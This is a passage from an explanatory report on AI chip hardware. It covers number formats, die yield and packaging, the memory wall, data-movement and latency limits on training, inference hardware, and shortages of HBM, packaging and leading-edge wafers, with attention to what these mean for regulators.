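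Number formats can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, which by the rough rule would make chips at most four times as fast. That is optimistic, because the scaling factors would take up a growing share of the data. Epoch AI judges that formats have little or no room to shrink further, although Microsoft researchers have trained language models whose parameters take just three values (−1, 0 and 1). Those models still used 8 bits for the data that the parameters multiply, so they do not show that all of a model's arithmetic can work at such low precision.

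Nvidia can also speed up one number format by slowing down others, but only while the others have speed left to lose. The B300 performs 50 per cent more 4-bit operations per second than the B200 with the same number of transistors. Tom's Hardware reports that this made it slower on 8-bit integers and on the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations need. According to Nvidia, a server with eight B200s performs 296 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and one with eight B300s performs 10 trillion.

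Rubin's designers made a similar choice when they doubled the width of its matrix units for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. Developers who still train in 16-bit arithmetic get a 1.6-fold gain from Rubin, compared with a 3.5-fold gain for those who have moved to 8-bit.

### Why chipmakers split large dies

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, called a reticle, onto one rectangular field of the wafer at a time, and the size of that field limits the size of a die. The largest field is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and TechSpot puts the practical limit for a die at about 800. The A100's die, at 826 square millimetres according to Nvidia, already filled nearly the whole field. High-NA EUV machines print finer patterns, but they will tighten the limit because their field is half the size.

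Manufacturing defects are another reason to avoid large dies. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

**yield = e^(−A × D)**

Here A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative value for a mature process, the yield is 45 per cent for a die of 800 square millimetres and 82 per cent for one of 200.

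A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and, ignoring waste at the edge, has room for about 88 of the large dies or 353 of the small ones. Of these, 40 large dies or 289 small ones work, and 289 small dies are enough for 72 processors of four dies each. Splitting the die therefore produces 1.8 times as many processors from the same wafer.

This advantage depends on testing the small dies before joining them. If the manufacturer joined four untested dies, all four would be good only 45 per cent of the time, the same as for one large die. Joining also causes losses. If each attachment succeeds 99 per cent of the time, about 69 of the 72 processors survive.

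Designers can also make a large die tolerate defects. The full H100 die has 144 cores, but Nvidia sells the main version with 132 of them working, so a die with one bad core can still be sold. In the example, 95 per cent of the large dies have no more than two defects. If those defects all fell in cores that Nvidia could switch off, it could sell nearly every die. Small dies therefore save less than the simple formula suggests, which helps explain why Nvidia still builds its packages from dies as large as the reticle allows.

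### How advanced packaging works

Blackwell and Rubin get past the reticle limit by joining two large dies in one package. Blackwell's dies exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, and software treats them as a single chip. TSMC's CoWoS process assembles such a package roughly as follows.

1. A memory manufacturer builds vertical copper connections through its memory dies, thins them and stacks them on a base die. Rubin's stacks are 12 memory dies high.
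2. TSMC makes an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. The original interposer was one sheet of silicon. Blackwell uses a version called CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring and a cheaper material fills the rest.
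3. Machines place the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer and attach them with thousands of tiny solder bumps.
4. The interposer goes onto a larger base, the substrate, which connects it to the circuit board. A metal lid on top spreads the heat.

Solder bumps can merge if they are too close together. Hybrid bonding avoids solder by pressing two very flat dies together until their copper pads fuse. The pads can be less than 10 micrometres apart, compared with about 40 for typical solder bumps, so at least 16 times as many connections fit into the same area.

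With so many connections, designers can stack logic dies as well as memory, a technique called 3D stacking. AMD's MI300X, launched in 2023, has eight computing dies bonded on top of four base dies. The base dies hold on-chip memory (SRAM) and the links to the rest of the package. AMD makes them on an older process, which reduces performance only slightly because SRAM and external links gain little from newer nodes.

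### What limits the size of a package?

Heat is the most immediate problem. Rubin's maximum power per unit area of its large dies is almost three times the A100's. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has liquid metal between its lid and the cold plate that cools it, and a layer of gold to stop the metal from corroding the lid. Stacking logic on logic would concentrate the heat further.

Large packages also bend, because silicon expands less than the substrate beneath it when both heat up. The difference in expansion grows with the size of the package. If a package warps too far, connections crack or the lid loses contact with the dies. Blackwell's lid helps keep its package flat. For Rubin, Nvidia split the lid in two and added a stiffener.

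Notebookcheck reported before Rubin's launch that Rubin's package would cover four times the reticle area, up from 3.3 times for Blackwell. At that size, no more than 20 interposers fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. A failed assembly also costs more as packages grow, because it can waste parts that worked. With two logic dies, eight memory stacks and a 99 per cent success rate for each attachment, about one package in ten would fail.

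None of these limits has stopped packages from growing yet. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with four reticle-sized dies and twice Rubin's advertised speed. Doubling the silicon could account for all of that gain. A regulatory limit on performance per chip can therefore become outdated because manufacturers put more silicon into each package, even if the silicon hardly improves.

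The meaning of "chip" also varies. In 2025 Nvidia counted each large die as a GPU and called its planned Rubin rack the NVL144. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia went back to counting packages that December, so the same rack became the NVL72. A rule that limits the number or performance of chips has to define a chip as either a die or a package.

### Racks and whole wafers

Nvidia's racks extend the same idea beyond the package. An NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs through switches, so that each GPU can exchange data directly with every other. Each Blackwell GPU can transfer 1.8 terabytes per second this way, and Nvidia doubled that rate for Rubin. Both rates are well below the 10 terabytes per second between the two dies of a Blackwell package, so the 72 GPUs are not quite equivalent to one enormous chip.

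Cooling is harder too. The first Blackwell racks drew more than 100 kilowatts each, which many data centres could not handle. Nvidia therefore sold a version that spread the same chips over two racks, but it offers Rubin only in the dense, single-rack version.

One Rubin rack performs 1.26 × 10¹⁸ dense 8-bit operations per second, about as many as 640 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, three such racks could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in 90 days. Their GPUs would draw about half a megawatt. The same run in 16-bit arithmetic would need 12 racks.

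Cerebras, a Californian company, does not cut the wafer into separate dies. It prints the same pattern across the wafer and adds wiring over the gaps where a saw would normally cut. Its WSE-3 processor measures about 46,000 square millimetres, more than 50 times the area of an H100 die, and has four trillion transistors. At the defect rate from the earlier example, each processor would contain about 46 defects, so Cerebras divides it into hundreds of thousands of tiny cores and routes data around the bad ones.

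TechSpot reports that the WSE-3 has 7,000 times the memory bandwidth of leading conventional chips, because its memory is on the wafer itself. But that memory, which is SRAM, holds only 44 gigabytes, about half as much as the H100's separate memory stacks. A large model therefore needs several wafers or memory outside them. Wafer-scale chips exceed the reticle limit, but they are still a small part of the market.

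### Trends in performance, price and efficiency

Epoch AI's overview, updated in November 2026, finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, or about tenfold every five years. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the raw rate of operations grew only about 20 per cent a year, with Tensor Cores and lower-precision number formats providing further gains.

According to the same overview, price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown by about 32 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds faster growth of 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, uses the 49 per cent figure.

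The higher estimate divides the total performance of all chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so a chip gains nothing by simply doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Price-performance on this measure rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Three years of data that include one such switch are a weak basis for a forecast, so 32 per cent is the safer figure for projections of five or ten years.

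Even this measure depends partly on number formats. At the end of 2025, the B300 offered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, compared with 1.76 times for the B200. The B300's lead over the B200 comes entirely from its extra 4-bit speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, its ratio would be about 1.55, lower than the B200's.

Profit margins also affect price-performance. Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88, but Epoch AI based that figure on what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the chip, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, price-performance could jump without any advance in chipmaking.

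Epoch AI gives a growth rate for energy efficiency of roughly 40 per cent a year, but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29 per cent. The lower rate fits other evidence somewhat better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers rose by 34 per cent a year, almost entirely because of better chips. The improvement from the A100 to Rubin comes to 30 per cent a year in 8-bit arithmetic.

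In 16-bit arithmetic, the same step comes to 14 per cent a year. This may be a better guide to the 2030s, when using shorter numbers can no longer help much. The power savings TSMC promises for A14 over N2 work out at a similar 10 to 13 per cent a year. The difference matters for finding hidden clusters. At 30 per cent a year, the power needed to match 100,000 H100s would fall from 130 megawatts to 13 in about nine years, but at 14 per cent it would take nearly 18 years.

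## Why is moving data harder to speed up than arithmetic?

A chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrives as fast as its arithmetic units can use it. Memory and network links have been getting faster for decades, but arithmetic has improved more quickly. Engineers call the resulting limit the memory wall. It makes peak FLOP/s a poor guide to how well a chip runs a trained model.

### The roofline model

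Engineers estimate how fast a program can run on a given chip with the roofline model:

**attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move to or from its memory. Operations per byte, also called arithmetic intensity, is the number of operations performed for each byte moved, which depends on the program.

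The H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations for each byte moved. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time.

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, at two bytes per number, so it moves at least 6n² bytes. That gives n/3 operations per byte, which exceeds 295 when n is above about 890. The table uses n = 8,192.

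Suppose one H100 generates text for a single user with a 30-billion-parameter model. For each new token, the chip reads all 60 gigabytes of parameters and uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition.

| On one H100, 16-bit numbers | Large matrix multiplication | One token for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.1 trillion | 60 billion |
| Bytes moved | 0.4 billion | 60 billion |
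| Operations per byte | 2,731 | 1 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 1.1 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Time to move the data | 0.12 ms | 18 ms |
| What sets the speed | arithmetic | memory |

The second program runs at 0.3 per cent of the chip's peak and produces at most 56 tokens per second. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would produce no more.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on an Intel processor, using two older language models of similar size. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates one token at a time. They needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to fetch far more data.

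Operators get around the problem by serving many users in one batch. The chip then reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, so it does about 100 operations per byte for a batch of 100 users. Larger batches make each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Rubin system from the benchmarking group MLCommons. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 per second but only 32 for each user, and some users waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

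Batching also doesn't help with data that belongs to one user. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, called the KV cache, and reads them again for each new token. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B needs about 0.33 megabytes of cache per token in 16-bit numbers, based on its published dimensions. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes, two-fifths of an H100's memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, finds that long conversations with AI agents fill HBM and force operators to move part of the cache to slower memory.

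### How fast have memory and links improved?

Gholami and colleagues compared server hardware over about 20 years, starting in 1998. Peak FLOP/s grew 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, peak FLOP/s grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold, and link bandwidth 30-fold.

Nvidia's recent chips do not follow part of that trend. The next table combines the speeds given earlier with memory and link bandwidths from Nvidia's specifications. Dataku, a technology blog, also lists a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second for the B200. The last column shows how many operations each chip can do in its fastest format in the time it takes to fetch one number in that format.

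| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth (both directions) | 16-bit operations per byte | Operations per number, fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 1.6 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 200 | 400 |
| H100 (2022) | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 295 | 590 |
| B200 (2024) | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 310 | 625 |
| B300 (2025) | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 310 | 940 |
| Rubin (2026) | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 180 | 795 |

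From the A100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 14-fold and 16-bit arithmetic speed 13-fold. Memory has therefore kept up with arithmetic since 2020 for 16-bit work, but it has fallen behind for shorter numbers. Halving the length of a number halves the data to move, but Nvidia has more than doubled arithmetic speed at some of these steps, so a program must now do twice as many operations on each number it fetches to keep the chip busy. Links between chips have become only six times faster, a gain of about 35 per cent a year, although each chip can now reach 71 others at that speed instead of seven.

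### How HBM works and what HBM4 changes

HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. To read a bit, the memory connects a whole row of capacitors to sensors that detect very small charges. This takes tens of nanoseconds, and the delay has been harder to reduce than bandwidth has been to increase. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) puts the long-run improvement in memory performance at only 7 per cent a year, against 60 per cent for processors. That figure is far below the bandwidth growth Gholami and colleagues found, and better matches the slower improvement in delay.

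Designers therefore increase bandwidth by reading many rows at once and sending the bits over many wires. An ordinary memory module has 64 data wires, while each HBM stack on the H100 has 1,024, each carrying about 5.2 billion bits per second. Five stacks together deliver the chip's 3.35 terabytes per second. This many wires fit only because the stacks sit on the interposer a few millimetres from the logic die. The short wires also use less energy per bit.

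HBM4, which the standards body JEDEC published in 2025, doubles the number of data wires to 2,048 per stack. At the standard's 8 billion bits per second per wire, a stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second. Each of Rubin's eight stacks delivers 2.75 terabytes per second, so its wires must run at about 10.7 billion bits per second. Of the 2.75-fold gain over Blackwell, a factor of two comes from the extra wires and the rest from faster signals. The standard also allows stacks of up to 16 memory dies, and manufacturers have started making the base die on a logic process, which leaves room for more complex circuits under the memory. Rubin still holds 288 gigabytes, the same as the B300.

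This gain will be difficult to repeat because a die's edge grows more slowly than its area. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area and the number of arithmetic units it can hold, but only doubles the edge where memory stacks connect. The reticle limit also caps the length of that edge on each die. A package with more dies has more total edge, but some of it has to carry the links between the dies.

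Power is another constraint. At 4 picojoules per bit, a roughly typical figure for HBM, moving 3.35 terabytes per second takes about 107 of the H100's 700 watts. Ten times the bandwidth at the same energy per bit would take more than the whole chip draws now. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research agenda for the next decade, considers stacking memory and logic in three dimensions essential because it shortens the wires further. Such stacking puts heat-sensitive memory directly against the hottest part of the package. HBM is already scarce and expensive without it.

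### Splitting a training run across a cluster

Data moves more slowly with each step away from the chip. An H100 exchanges data with its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second, with the other chips in its server at 450 in each direction, and with other servers at about 50. Very little of this traffic is training data. According to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for AI infrastructure, training a language model typically uses less than one megabyte of text per second. The chips mainly exchange intermediate results and updates to the model's parameters.

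How much they exchange depends on how developers divide the work. Large runs combine several methods:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data, and the groups combine their parameter updates after every step.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits each matrix across several chips, which must add up their partial results within every layer.
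- **Pipeline parallelism** assigns different layers to different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.

Some models also divide each layer into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Developers can put the experts on different chips.

The roofline limits all of these methods. Splitting a matrix multiplication among more chips gives each chip a smaller piece, which involves fewer operations per byte moved. Developers could compensate by enlarging the batch, which in training is the set of tokens the model processes before each update. But beyond a critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the update.

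Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how far training can grow before these problems dominate. They reduced a language model to its large matrix multiplications and made the following assumptions:

- The run lasts three months on servers of eight GPUs each.
- The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that an influential 2022 study found most efficient.
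- The batch is about four million tokens and grows only slowly, with the sixth root of training compute.
- The model has about 100 layers, a number that also grows slowly with its size.
- No chip ever fails, and a program finds the best mix of parallelism for each run.

They defined the limit as the point where utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. For models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, they put it at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with H100s and 3 × 10²⁸ with A100s. The H100 does slightly worse, despite being newer, because the speed of its arithmetic improved more than the speed of its connections. If training compute kept growing at its 2024 rate, developers would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years.

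Training can continue past this point, but less efficiently. In the paper's approximation, doubling the number of chips would still make the cluster 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast overall.

Faster networks can also greatly raise the limit. In the paper's simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the fourth power of the bandwidth between servers. If a 72-chip Blackwell rack replaces the eight-chip server, and each chip has the same outside connection as an H100, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the H100 result. Doubling the speed of those outside connections would raise the result another 16-fold. The estimate is also imprecise because it depends so steeply on bandwidth, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their formula only to within one or two factors of ten.

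### The latency wall

Latency is the delay before a message or calculation finishes, however little data it involves. A developer can buy more bandwidth by adding links, but extra links do not shorten the delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it. The largest possible three-month run follows from that figure:

1. Each update needs a pass forward through 100 layers and a pass back, with two multiplications per layer each way. These 400 multiplications have to happen in order, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
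2. Three months therefore have room for about 2.2 billion updates.
3. At four million tokens per update, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model has about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training compute is six times parameters times tokens, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

No number of extra chips can raise this total. Utilisation starts to suffer from latency well before it, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

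The number of updates determines both the amount of data and the size of the model, so the ceiling changes with the square of several quantities, including training time and latency. A nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month run, and cutting latency tenfold would raise the ceiling a hundredfold. Developers often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, with everything else unchanged, the ceiling would be ten times lower.

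The paper's simulations show how far better hardware would extend the range of efficient training.

| Hardware | Limit without experts | Limit with experts |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All chips linked at the speed found inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

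Neither improvement helps much alone. A tenfold cut in latency may also be the most that anything like current technology allows, since communication between chips would then take almost as little time as reading a chip's own memory.

Changes to the models could matter more than hardware. Using wider models with fewer layers reduces the number of operations that must run in sequence. Training with larger batches takes fewer updates. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek have reported that the useful batch size grows with about the cube root of training compute instead of the sixth root. If that held at every scale, efficient training could continue to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size.

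In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI similarly put the latency limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP for runs of two to nine months. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Erdil worked at Epoch AI and both estimates rest on the same argument. Epoch AI expected electricity and then chip supply to constrain developers sooner, and judged runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. Developers may also run out of money first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Regulators should therefore not count on the latency limit to stop training runs from growing this decade.

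### Inference and reinforcement learning

Memory and the links between chips matter most for inference, which already takes up about half or more of AI compute. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). A regulator who tracked only FLOP/s would have missed more than half the increase.

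Much of the difference probably comes from rack-scale systems. SemiAnalysis measured up to 65 times the throughput on a rack of B300s as on a well-tuned H100 system, both using 8-bit numbers, although the B300's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. In mixture-of-experts models, a rack of 72 chips can give each chip a few experts and send it the relevant tokens from every user. The chip then reads each expert's parameters once for many tokens, so it does more operations per byte. This works only if the links between chips are fast. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki, the advantage shrinks for very small batches, which fit on a single server of eight chips.

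Memory capacity can have a similar effect. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, B300s cost 20 per cent more per hour than B200s and were 50 per cent faster at 4-bit arithmetic. Those figures alone would suggest 1.25 times the performance per dollar, but the measured gain was as high as 2.31 times, because the larger memory made it possible to divide the model across the rack more efficiently.

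These are best cases, and part of the gain came from a one-time step from eight closely linked chips to 72. Rubin's standard rack still has 72. One year of 4.6-fold growth during that transition is therefore a poor basis for a long forecast. Demand is also rising. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage soon, especially for agents that work with long contexts.

Chipmakers have also begun to use different hardware for the two stages of inference. Reading a prompt involves many tokens at once, so arithmetic limits the speed. Generating the answer depends on memory, which favours chips that keep the model in fast SRAM. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, Nvidia took over the team of Groq, which makes such chips, in a $20 billion deal, and OpenAI runs models on Cerebras's wafer-sized processors. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Groq-based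 rack is already in production. A limit on FLOP/s alone would do little to restrict such hardware, which helps explain why US export rules also refer to memory bandwidth.

Reinforcement learning brings the same problem into training. The model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to favour the better ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If generation runs at 10 per cent utilisation and the updates at 40 per cent, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but 57 per cent of the chip time. Utilisation over the whole run is then 23 per cent, so an outsider who assumed 40 per cent would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 1.75.

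Long tasks also add delay. At 161 tokens per second, the rate for a single user in the lightly loaded Rubin test, an attempt of one million tokens takes about 1.7 hours. If every update had to wait for a new set of such attempts, three months would allow only about 1,250 updates. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by updating the model while other attempts are still running. They can also generate more attempts at once, since separate copies of the model exchange little data while they run. Generating attempts therefore needs much less network bandwidth than the training runs that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled, and it is easier to spread across distant sites.

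## What limits the number of AI chips that can be made?

Memory limits the number of AI chips as well as their speed. A finished chip needs a logic die, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and space on a packaging line, so output depends on whichever of these is scarcest. Packaging was the scarcest in 2024, and memory was in 2025. By late 2026, the most advanced logic and the lithography machines that print it were also in short supply.

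### From wafer to package

TSMC builds logic dies layer by layer on silicon wafers in factories called fabs, using ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest patterns. Most AI chips use TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three fabs can run, according to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* from If Anyone Builds It. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also use some EUV machines to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that TSMC packages with the logic dies.

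Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, and starts packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Spare components can therefore become chips within a few months, but shortages last because new fabs take years to build.

### Packaging ran short first, then memory

In May 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much of the world's supply of each component went to four US chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. For each quarter, Epoch took the number of chips made for these companies, multiplied it by the amount of the component in each chip, and divided the result by world supply.

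Supply is the harder part to estimate because manufacturers don't publish it. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market, so world supply was roughly 445,000. Epoch AI estimates total HBM revenue by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. Epoch AI's 3-nanometre estimates for 2025 are close to those of SemiAnalysis, at 4 to 13 per cent higher. Its quarterly HBM figures are less certain because they depend on analysts' estimates of market share.

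| Component | Main makers | Share of supply used by the four designers | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all in late 2025 | 52% | 63% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | nearly all in early 2025, then 80–85% | 19% | 15% |
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | TSMC | about 11% in 2024 and 2025 | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | various | no estimate | 15% | about 10% |

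Packaging became less scarce during 2025 as TSMC added capacity, but HBM became scarcer because the designers moved to chips with more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. The four designers' spending on HBM rose by about $20 billion between 2024 and 2025, but the whole HBM market grew by only $17 billion, from $18 billion to $35 billion, so other buyers must have received less. Chinese customers had bought heavily in 2024, until new US export controls restricted sales to them.

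Prices and order books are better evidence of a shortage than a high share of use, and they also indicate one for memory. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI chips, so the largest designers would use most of the supply even if it were plentiful. HBM's share of cost has probably risen too. Epoch AI gives a range of 48 to 56 per cent for early 2024 and 60 to 67 per cent for late 2025 if only the cost of memory is uncertain. The ranges would overlap only if the cost estimates for memory and all the other components were wrong in opposite directions.

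### HBM is sold out for 2027

In October 2026 SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. *Demand is twice supply* (Dong, 2026, in Chinese) reports that this includes volumes still under negotiation. Signed contracts with 14 large customers cover a little over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). The company expects the shortage to last through 2030. It told investors that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, though buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need.

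The other two makers are in a similar position. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects supply to stay tight in 2028 (Kwon, *Samsung Electronics: next year's HBM sold out*, 2026, in Korean). Micron has agreed to sell most of its 2027 HBM (Bao, *Micron earnings call*, 2026, in Chinese). All three companies benefit when customers believe memory is scarce, but their profits are evidence that it is. Micron kept 87 per cent of its revenue after production costs in its latest quarter (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026).

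Most of memory makers' extra revenue comes from higher prices. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* reports that consumer memory prices roughly quadrupled between September and November 2025. SK Hynix's quarterly revenue more than quadrupled in a year, yet the company expects demand for DRAM to grow only about 25 per cent in 2027. Samsung says that new fabs take time to build and that the next two generations of HBM have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, so each wafer will produce fewer dies. Manufacturers can switch capacity from ordinary memory to HBM, but Micron says each bit of HBM takes up about as much wafer capacity as three bits of standard DRAM.

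Chip designers can build more chips from a limited memory supply by putting less memory on each one. SK Hynix says some customers are moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight to get more stacks from the same supply. A thousand dies make 83 stacks of 12 or 125 stacks of eight, enough for 50% more chips. Denser dies in the next generation will make up for part of the lost memory per chip. Forecasts of chip numbers based on HBM supply depend on how much memory each chip will carry.

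### Packaging keeps growing, and so do the packages

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity. The analysts' figures that Epoch AI uses are:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites "market chatter" that monthly output will at least double again in 2027. This deserves little weight because TSMC had not yet settled its equipment orders when Chen wrote in July, and the machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC's own statements are less specific. It plans 13 fabs for advanced logic and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and another five or six plants abroad.

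The number of packages grows more slowly than the number of wafers, because each package is getting larger. *TSMC earnings call* (Zhang, 2026, in Chinese) reports that TSMC told investors in October it was mass-producing packages with five times the reticle area and developing versions with nine and 14 times the reticle area. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for 16 of the smallest of these packages but only five of the largest. Larger packages hold more silicon, so computing power per packaging wafer need not fall. But large rectangles waste more of a round wafer, and TSMC is developing a process that uses panels instead.

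### Pressure on 3 and 2 nanometres

Logic was the easiest component to get in 2024 and 2025. The four designers used only 11 per cent of leading-edge wafers, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. In principle, they could have increased their use ninefold without a new fab.

That reserve is shrinking, particularly at 3 nanometres, the node that Rubin and Google's TPUv7 use. *TSMC's quarterly net profit hits a record high* (Zheng, 2026, in Chinese) reports that 3-nanometre chips brought in 33 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and 5-nanometre chips 28 per cent. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue as a year earlier, 3-nanometre wafer sales doubled over the year to about $13 billion, while 5-nanometre sales rose about 5 per cent.

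TSMC is adding a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, and has brought forward its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027. It expects to double its 2-nanometre output in 2027. But its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow. Some demand is moving to Samsung, which expects orders for its processes at 8 nanometres and below to exceed its capacity in 2027. Terafab, a new chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, may end up relying on TSMC. Wei described talks about the project and insisted that TSMC would have to operate any joint plant.

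New logic and memory fabs both need ASML's machines. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. It planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Both increases together would raise yearly output by 69 per cent. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML no longer expects this to be enough to meet demand and is looking for ways to expand further. Customers are already trying to secure machines for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

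AI chip production could grow by more than 30 per cent a year despite these figures. EUV machines work for many years, so each year's sales add to the existing fleet. If fabs had 300 machines and ASML delivered 60 in a year, the fleet would grow by 20 per cent. AI chip production could grow much faster than the fleet if fabs kept shifting wafers from other products, as they have done so far, and each wafer could also provide more computing power.

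Chip shortages restrict the world's total supply more than they restrict the largest developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company could own between 10 and 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. A developer whose share rose from 10 to 40 per cent would have four times as many chips even if the world's stock didn't grow. The report therefore concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, provided investment continues. Smaller developers, and governments that want their own clusters, are more exposed to a shortage.

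### The cost of a fab

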